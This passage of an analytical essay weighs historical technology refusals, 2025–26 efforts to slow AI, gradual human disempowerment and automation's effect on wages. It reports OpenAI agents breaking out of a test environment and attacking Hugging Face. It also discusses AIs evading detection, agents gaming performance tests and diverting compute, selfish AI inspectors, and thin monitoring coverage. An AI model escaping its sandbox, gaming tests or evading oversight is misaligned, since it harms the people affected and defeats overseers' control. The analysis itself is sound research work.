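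Biological weapons are a closer match to AI, since armies wanted them and the same laboratories can make vaccines. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them took effect in 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons until the early 1990s. Still, the ban has survived for half a century, and no government now openly defends having such weapons. Nixon found them easier to give up because they were unreliable in battle and America already had nuclear weapons. Countries could also cheat secretly on an AI ban, and generals don't regard AI as unreliable or redundant.

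Cost and noise were the main obstacles to supersonic airliners. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom. Britain and France flew Concorde until 2003 but sold none to foreign airlines. The overland ban had been in place for more than fifty years when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in 2025. It left the aircraft legal but removed many of the routes that might have made them profitable. Strict liability for damage, or limits on data centres, could affect AI in a similar way without banning any model. However, airlines could stay in business without supersonic aircraft, while a company with weaker AI might lose its customers to a rival abroad.

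Nuclear power shows that a country can refuse a technology it has already built. Austria finished a power station at Zwentendorf, then narrowly voted in 1978 not to switch it on, and it has never run. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France and China kept theirs. Barnett and colleagues argue convincingly that countries could refuse nuclear power because they had coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity. They assume that AI has no comparable substitute, but people, helped by existing AI, are an obvious one for most of its uses. Refusing superintelligence would slow growth and delay cures, but people could still heal the sick and run factories.

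The substitutes are worse for military uses, so Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the fairer test. Nobody prevented their invention, but they have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and no one has used one in war since 1945. Controls on uranium and plutonium helped, and controls on advanced chips could do the same for AI, but software is easier to steal than plutonium. Limiting the spread of AI would also do little to reassure someone who thinks that one superintelligence, anywhere, would be enough to make people obsolete.

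All these refusals were easier because the technology offered little, or because something else did nearly the same job. Neither is true of AI in war or in fast-moving markets. But if the warnings about control are correct, advanced AI would be uncontrollable and therefore no use to the country that built it. Governments that came to believe this would have a selfish reason to hold back, which they never had with a reliable weapon.

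### Attempts to slow AI in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. More than 100,000 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed its call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Unlike the March 2023 letter, the statement set conditions that could take decades to meet, but it too relied on persuasion.

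By the following autumn the people building AI were asking for a slowdown as well. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents took a cybersecurity test that required them to find hidden answers by exploiting flaws in software. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) explains that some of the tasks had no known solution, but the agents kept looking for one. They broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its work on new models.

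OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He also wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, which is the same reasoning as in the first payoff table. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, investors had meanwhile put $650 million into one start-up pursuing self-improving AI.

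A few days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The steps were outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company, then agreed limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. The evaluators matter most for the race because they would let each company check that its rivals were keeping their word. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Elon Musk endorsed pacing but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect some jobs for a while but would not stop AI systems from improving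 themselves inside the companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and so encourages others to race. OpenAI's stated position goes slightly further, as the company says it will advocate international standards for deciding when development should "slow or stop". But Axios also quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who accuses the company of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits.

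Governments were less willing to slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The audits could later help verify a slowdown, but the signatories didn't agree to one. Washington and Beijing also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

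Some local authorities have refused to support the data centres AI depends on. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large one. Residents had objected mainly to its use of water and electricity, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on superintelligence. The developer continued the project without the city. As with Austria's power station, a refusal in one place doesn't bind its neighbours, so slowing the industry would take refusals from a great many towns.

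International agreements on AI have had little force. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they set no limits on it. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general declaration. That August, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments can discuss it, but neither has the power to stop AI development.

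This weakens the claim that nobody involved can imagine stopping, though none of it amounts to refusal. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has met people in the industry who want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop alone. They are describing a coordination problem, which governments exist partly to solve. The American and Chinese governments have still not signed a shared limit, and theirs are the most important signatures missing.

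### Delay and prevention

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology, but deny that they can give it up forever. Much of the dispute about inevitability therefore concerns how long a delay can last and whether a long delay would be worthwhile.

A permanent ban lasts only as long as people keep renewing it. If a ban on superintelligence had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of lasting about 13 years and only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50. If the annual risk were 1 per cent, the chance of lasting 50 years would be about 60 per cent. At any constant risk above zero, the ban would eventually fail, and in that sense Bostrom's conjecture could be true. But the risk could fall as inspection improved and people got used to the ban, as they have with bans on cloning, or rise as chips got cheaper.

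Delay would also postpone any cures that advanced AI might bring. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring cures that extend billions of lives, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. That is about 0.4 per cent of everyone alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. If he is even roughly right, the delay is worthwhile, but a delay that nobody used for research or public debate would be hard to justify.

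A ban on superintelligence would leave less capable AI in use. Companies and governments could build nothing more powerful and still let existing systems make more of their decisions each year.

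## Can competition displace human decisions without anyone choosing it?

People could lose most of their influence by handing decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason. This would not require machines to revolt or anyone to decide to give up power. Researchers call it gradual disempowerment.

One early description of this displacement comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people in the United States. Joy found the passage in an advance copy of a book by Ray Kurzweil and quoted it in the essay where he proposed relinquishment. Two newspapers had published Kaczynski's manifesto under duress, to try to end the attacks.

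Kaczynski imagined machines that could do everything better than people. He expected people to let the machines make more of their decisions because the results were better. Society would meanwhile become so complex that people could no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently. By then they would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power voluntarily, or the machines to seize it.

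Kaczynski's passage explains why people would start to delegate decisions to machines, but it leaves out competition, which is why they would carry on even after they saw where it was leading. A hospital that uses a computer for diagnosis can keep training doctors in case the computer fails, but training them costs money, and a rival that doesn't can charge less.

### Institutions that need people less

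*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underestimate, because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people. If AI took over most human work and thought, both reasons would weaken together, since a strike achieves little against a company that doesn't need the strikers.

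The paper uses a cup of coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it to earn money, and customers can buy it because they are paid for their own work. Consumers accounted for about 70 per cent of US spending when the paper came out, and labour's share of national income had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would increasingly serve whoever had it, including other automated companies. The expectation of automation could speed this up. Few people will spend years learning a skill they expect a machine to have by the time they finish, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for machines.

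Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that destroyed its own community usually disappeared with it, which limited how harmful ideas could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of what circulates could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same personality in other companies' models. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

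Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers built schools and extended the vote in large part because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Even an oil state needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a state with automated police would not need them. Legislation might also become so complicated that citizens could understand it only with an AI's help.

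Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may fail to correct each other. If a state taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them. Companies that grew rich from AI could also spend their money on changing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art reaches more people than before while the states around them make most of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. Predicting the second outcome requires much more evidence than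 predicting the first.

The historical argument is good but not decisive. Norway has drawn a large part of its public revenue from oil and gas for decades and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians rarely risk angering them. Institutions can evidently outlast the needs that helped create them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and hospitals, and working voters protect pensions partly because they expect to draw one. Nobody knows how long voting rights would last in a country that needed none of its citizens.

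### The firm that runs without people

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had described the competitive pressure two years earlier in evolutionary terms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin had formulated:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
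- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes. Web browsers meet all three, and Hendrycks expected AI systems to meet them too. Companies adapt AI systems for different jobs, build new models from old ones, and copy whatever works. He concluded that the most successful AIs would be selfish, meaning only that they would spread at others' expense, whether or not they intended to. Like Vinge, he expected strict rules to be a handicap. An AI told never to get caught will beat one told never to break the law whenever breaking it brings an advantage and nobody notices.

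Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will spread, but they don't determine which ones. People have bred dogs for friendliness for thousands of years, and customers might similarly select AI for obedience if they could recognise it. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where customers can't tell whether an AI is obedient, because a system that only appears obedient will then sell just as well. He accepted that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

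Selection can also act on companies, even when their machines aren't selfish. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and make its products. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop intervening. Every AI in it may be doing exactly what the owners asked. If owners throughout the world economy made the same choice, humans would lose control of commerce, even if no owner wanted that.

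The speed of the change depends on how much faster such companies grow. Say that automated firms start with 1 per cent of a market and grow at a yearly rate *g*, while human-run firms have the other 99 per cent and grow by 10 per cent a year. Automated firms reach half the market after

*t* = ln 99 / ln((1 + *g*) / 1.10) years.

| Yearly growth of automated firms | Time to reach half the market |
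|---|---|
| 10% | Never |
| 12% | About 255 years |
| 20% | About 53 years |
| 30% | About 28 years |

Human-run firms in this example keep growing, so their owners might not notice anything wrong for years. Limiting the number of automated firms at the start would help little. If these firms began with 0.1 per cent of the market instead of 1 per cent and grew by 30 per cent a year, they would still reach half the market in about 41 years.

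Closing the growth gap works much better. A tax that cut the automated firms' growth from 30 per cent to 10 per cent would hold them at 1 per cent of the market for as long as the tax lasted. A rule that made every firm wait for human approval of its major decisions could have the same effect. But a tax that removed only half the gap would delay the change from year 28 to year 53. Foreign firms would also have to pay the tax, at least on their sales in the country, or they would replace the domestic ones.

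Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits as stopgaps, because the more valuable AI becomes, the more a company gains by evading them. The limits may therefore be hard to maintain, but the process is inevitable only if nobody intervenes, and governments already enforce many taxes that companies would rather avoid. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a book chapter, describes where such systems will lead as "a design choice".

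### What people could bargain with

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests the hope that humans and AI will go on needing each other, so that both keep benefiting. In its model, humans and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up no more than it would lose without their help. If its output would fall by 30 per cent, it will give them up to 30 per cent of the resources. If people need 20 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, both sides can gain from a deal. Once the AI's output would fall by only 10 per cent without human help, no such deal exists, however productive the AI becomes.

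People could also threaten damage, for instance by cutting off power to data centres, but the same damage would matter less to an AI economy a thousand times larger. Mohseni concludes that when neither people's help nor their threats matter enough to the AI, people stay as well off as before only if the AI is aligned with them.

Competition could then replace aligned systems with selfish ones. An aligned system that leaves a tenth of its resources to people has less to grow with than a selfish one that leaves them nothing. In Mohseni's model, selfish systems spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that aligned systems give up. If inspectors catch half of the selfish systems and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 15 per cent, which is enough to protect a 10 per cent share. If they catch only a fifth, the expected penalty is 6 per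 cent, and the selfish systems spread. Drawing the inspectors from the same population of AIs is riskier still, because selfish inspectors don't report anyone. Even if aligned inspectors caught half of the selfish systems they checked, with the same 30 per cent penalty, selfish systems would take over once they made up more than a third of the population.

Mohseni's results depend largely on openly stated assumptions. The model assumes, rather than derives, that AI will depend less on people as it improves. The result that alignment must become almost perfect holds only if the AI's demand for resources has no limit. An AI with modest goals might leave people alone, in which case they would lose nothing.

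Economic growth could also make people very cheap to support. Mohseni accepts this but argues that an indifferent AI would have no reason to pay even a small amount. Laws could give it one, but someone would have to enforce them. If another AI enforces them, that AI must be aligned. If AI remains a tool, people's fate depends on whoever controls it, which raises the separate danger of a deliberate seizure of power.

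### Extinction without intent

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction. They quote a 2024 post by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who gave a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers, that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that kills everyone. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. These figures are his personal judgement.

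*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how competition might displace human decisions without anyone choosing it. In its scenario, chatbots take over business correspondence, and humanoid robots become common helpers. People befriend the robots, and a growing number of countries give them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AIs, which are better at policy and have no scandals. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon produce and buy most of the economy's output. Solar panels then earn more than crops on the same land. Food runs short, and pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse. People have too little money and too few votes to stop this, and most of them starve, although nobody set out to kill them.

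This scenario shows how kindness and profit could lead to the same result, but people could refuse at several points. While they were still the majority, they would have to let robots own property, vote and hold office. Later they would have to give up the farms. Hunger is much harder to overlook than a loss of influence, and governments usually treat the food supply as a matter of national security. People would starve only if they lost the power to respond before they noticed the shortage. Extinction by this route therefore seems much less likely than a loss of influence. Critch and Tsimerman present it as avoidable.

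### Owners, voters and loyal machines

People could lose control of decisions to machines even if they still own the companies and elect the governments, and so have the right to tell the machines to stop. Economists have long distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI that advises managers. If a system chooses which three options a board sees and how to describe them, it may be making the decision even though the board approves it.

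A board that suspected this could demand other options or change its adviser. The harder problem is competition, which also keeps AI companies racing. An owner who brings back human approval when rivals don't may lose customers to them. Voters can solve this by passing a law that binds all companies, provided they act while their votes still count.

Under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take the authority back. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights does not meet the test, but a country that could no longer grow food or defend itself without AI might be close, even if its constitution had not changed.

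Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to fight back long before that. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that speeds the process up. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also thinks Europe, China and the United States will adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ, so a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely.

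This is a serious gap in the original paper, though resistance doesn't always succeed. The textile workers failed to keep out the machines, and a country that adopts AI slowly may fall behind one that adopts it quickly. Strikes also have the most force while the employer still needs the strikers. Jedlička doesn't find the prospect of resistance comforting either, because fear of advanced AI could cause severe conflict before the AI arrives.

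Another objection is that aligned AI could defend its users. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with events. These delegates could warn their users about the trend and help them negotiate a law to stop it. That would partly answer Kaczynski's worry that society will become too complex for people to understand.

But an AI that is loyal to its own user can still help displace other people. A factory owner's AI would recommend replacing the staff, just as a loyal accountant might. The workers' AIs would object, and the outcome would depend on what the workers could still offer or threaten. Aligned AI would protect people in general only if it helped them make agreements that everyone had to keep.

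A last objection is that people can't lose control of the world because, as Ball concedes, nobody controls it now. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reply that control comes in levels and is held by particular people. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A woman with no influence over interest rates can still decide where to live and whom to marry, so she has a great deal of control to lose. On this definition, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if automated trading systems disrupted the food supply, shoppers would lose control of what they ate.

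Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst governments and ideologies have needed people to keep them going, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This dependence has protected people who controlled almost nothing, but AI could remove it.

### What researchers have measured

Some evidence comes from the companies that build AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They report that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity at the company each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every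 thousand, people read roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer.

People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But about 80 per cent of the time in Claude's working sessions at Anthropic is spent waiting for a human, which gives the company an obvious reason to involve humans less. Pistillo and colleagues say that leading AI companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

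These figures show delegation, but not necessarily a loss of control. Tax inspectors, for example, audit only a small share of returns, and most people still pay. Checking a small sample can be enough if it contains the right cases, but here other AIs select most of the cases people review, so the oversight depends on how well those AIs choose. AI companies are also the first to use their own tools, so their figures are a poor guide to how much courts and hospitals delegate.

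*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these cases, users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted sending them.

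Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a company that trained its AI to please users might make the problem worse. Among conversations on which users gave feedback, these also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users may have changed. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and the harm it concerns differs from a loss of political influence. Letting a chatbot write a love letter doesn't reduce a person's influence over the government, and Sharma and colleagues stress that the structural loss Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and more pervasive.

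*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index of how much power a person loses to an AI adviser. The index is what the person could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve while relying on the adviser, with both judged by the person's original goals. If someone could have scored 70 out of 100 alone and can expect only 60 with the adviser, the index is 10. The index does not account for the adviser changing what the person wants, which may be the more worrying kind of influence.

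Competition may also restrain AI. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, firms' AI agents divert computing power from useful work to tasks the owners never authorised, such as gaming a performance test, but they also give some weight to profit. When the agents divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws the agents back to it. But if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm, useful work becomes less rewarding, and the economy can get stuck at a high level of diversion.

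Pinter's central estimates imply little diversion for now, but they are a rough illustration at best because they come from asking AI models for plausible values. The restraint also protects only profits, so a firm could have perfectly disciplined agents and still have no human decision-makers.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes simulations in which groups had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Members could decide for themselves or delegate to an AI agent, and choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial strategy in the long run. This supports the prediction that delegation will spread, but it spread in the simulations because it helped people get what they wanted. The result doesn't show whether they could later take their decisions back.

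Researchers have not agreed how to tell helpful delegation from harmful loss of influence, or how to recognise the point beyond which people couldn't recover. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment needs a clearer formal definition. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, wants people to start by tracking AI's influence, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, which adds that the outcome isn't inevitable. It would be useful to track how much faster companies grow when AI makes their decisions than similar companies where people still do. None of these studies measures that difference, which in the market example determines whether displacement takes 28 years or never happens.

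## What human work would be worth beside machines that can do it all

If machines could do every job at least as well as a person, including physical jobs, companies and governments would need people's work much less. Even so, economists who accept the premise often expect people to keep working, but they disagree about how much the work would pay.

### Comparative advantage

The main argument that people would still have work relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do whatever costs them least in other work given up. Suppose a machine and a person can each write letters or mend shirts, and the machine is much better at both:

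| | Letters per hour | Shirts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | 100 | 50 |
| **Person** | 1 | 2 |

In the time the machine takes to mend a shirt, it could write two letters, while the person could write only half a letter in the time they take to mend one. The person and the machine's owner therefore both gain if the person mends shirts and trades them at any rate between half a letter and two letters per shirt. At 1.5 letters per shirt, the person gets three letters for an hour's mending, instead of the one they could have written in that time. The machine's owner gets each shirt for 1.5 letters instead of 2.

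In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) used the principle of comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. He imagined an amount of computing that would be worth $1,000 as a doctor for one appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor's appointment would be worth only $200, but the AI's owner would still use the computing for engineering, where it is worth more, and leave the patient to the human.

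This works only while computing is scarce. If companies built so many data centres that the same computing cost $500, a patient could buy an appointment worth $1,000 for $500, and the human doctor couldn't match that $500 gain even by working for nothing. Smith replies that a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for AI, so computing will never be free. He is probably right, but it could still become very cheap. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that good jobs were possible but not guaranteed, and that they depended on limits that apply to AI but not to people. He suggested laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

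Comparative advantage guarantees that trade leaves both sides better off than they would be without it, but Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, points out in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages can still be too low to buy enough food.

### The ceiling on pay

Suppose the machine in the table costs $50 an hour to run, so it can mend a shirt for $1 and write a letter for 50 cents. A person who mends two shirts an hour can then earn at most $2 an hour, because customers charged more than $1 a shirt would use the machine unless they wanted a human for the human's own sake. Comparative advantage still helps, because the person would earn only 50 cents an hour writing letters.

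If the machine's cost fell to $5 an hour, the most a person could earn would fall to 20 cents an hour. Shirts and letters would get cheaper too, so an hour's mending would still buy four letters. But if scarce land kept the price of a room at $20 a day, a day's rent would take a hundred hours' work at 20 cents an hour, up from ten at $2. Whether low pay means poverty depends largely on the price of things that machines can't make more cheaply, such as land.

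Barnett's long-run forecast rests on such resources. In his model, output depends on labour, capital and land, and AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones. If land earns a tenth of all income, and both labour and capital grow a thousandfold on the same land, wages are multiplied by

1000⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.5.

Technology would have to double productivity just to keep wages where they were. That may be easy with so many extra researchers, and Barnett thinks wages might well rise for years after machines can do everything. But he expects progress to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits, since even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

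### What happened to horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, which tractors had gradually replaced. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960. Horses had a comparative advantage in something too, but their numbers still fell. Smith explains that keeping them required urban land for stables and people's time for care, both of which had become more valuable in other uses.

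In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) gives several reasons why people should do better than horses did. One is that engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, while AI's lead over people varies from task to task, which leaves room to specialise. This is true, but it doesn't remove the ceiling on pay. The machine in the table is 100 times as good as the person at letters and only 25 times as good at shirts, and the person still earns no more than $2. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and earn less if the price of what they made fell far enough.

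He also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, so a farmer with a tractor still makes a living even though food is cheap. That has been true of every machine so far because somebody had to operate it. But if AI can drive the tractor as well as the farmer can, a better tractor raises the farmer's pay only if it also makes AI drivers more valuable.

The comparison with horses fails more clearly over property and politics. Unlike horses, people own the machines and can live on the income from them. People also vote, and Smith thinks most governments would tax AI's owners or limit AI's energy use before they let their citizens starve. But these differences protect people's incomes more than their wages, and the income from shares goes only to those who own them.

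### Wages on the way to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) model how wages might change as machines take over work. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, people can do every task, and machines can do more of them each year. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

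Where a machine can do a task at all, one unit of capital does as much of it as one unit of labour. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay high, only as long as

share of tasks that machines can do < *K* / (*K* + *L*),

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. The right-hand side is the machines' share of the combined workforce. With the starting values in the simulations, *K* = 4.6 and *L* = 1, it is about 82 per cent. If machines could suddenly do 90 per cent of tasks, the remaining 10 per cent wouldn't keep everyone busy. Some people would have to compete with machines directly, and everyone's wage would fall to what a unit of capital earns. But if investment had meanwhile raised *K* to 20, the limit would be 95 per cent and labour would still be scarce. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment.

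| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail of harder ones only slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

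With this model's starting values, wages collapse to about 36 per cent of their original level, then stay there while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year.

The result depends on what else the model includes. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. If they instead assume that AI also automates research, better technology makes everyone more productive, and wages can rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both forces are plausible, but they don't combine them in one model, so the paper can't show which would affect wages more.

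They also consider a government that limits automation to keep wages growing. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would have to intervene from about year 14. Wages would then rise indefinitely, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. At that point it would be far cheaper to let the machines work and share out the proceeds, if the government could collect them.

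### Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed"

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at where the economy would end up once computing had become abundant and AI could do any kind of work with enough of it. He divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy and food, science, logistics and national security.
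- **Supplementary work** can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, judging and perhaps academic economics.

Restrepo shows that AI would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people might do some of it too. Comparative advantage would not leave any kind entirely to people. If AI did only some kinds, their output would grow with the supply of computing, while the output of the kinds left to people would stay fixed and limit growth. It would then be worth using AI for those as well.

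People might keep some supplementary work to themselves because, as Fortune (2026) summarises it, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. Such jobs could be pleasant and secure, but they couldn't pay more than the cost of the computing that would replace them, or somebody would automate them.

Wages would therefore stop rising while the economy kept growing, and labour's share of income would approach zero. By Restrepo's figures, this could take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the computers, so computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to catch up. Better algorithms would shorten this, because AI may need fewer operations than a brain to do the same work.

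Restrepo also finds, more hopefully, that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they wouldn't accept less outside it. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models start from different economies. In Restrepo's economy before AGI, there is no computing and people produce everything by themselves. In Korinek and Suh's model, people working without any capital would earn exactly the wage that follows the collapse. Workers today earn more than that because they have machines that help them but can't replace them. Restrepo's result is therefore less reassuring about present wages than it seems.

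The zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if these resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but someone who owns no land could still be worse off.

He ends by discussing the loss of purpose. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

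### Work that people want from people

The strongest argument for lasting high wages is that customers sometimes care who does the work. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, yet people still pay to watch human players. If a customer wants a human, no amount of computing can exactly replace one, so the ceiling on pay no longer applies.

Such work could support high pay even if it made up only a small part of the economy. Employees now get roughly half of national income in the United States. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger, and people spend a tenth of their income on work they specifically want from humans. Total pay would be

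0.10 × 10 = 1,

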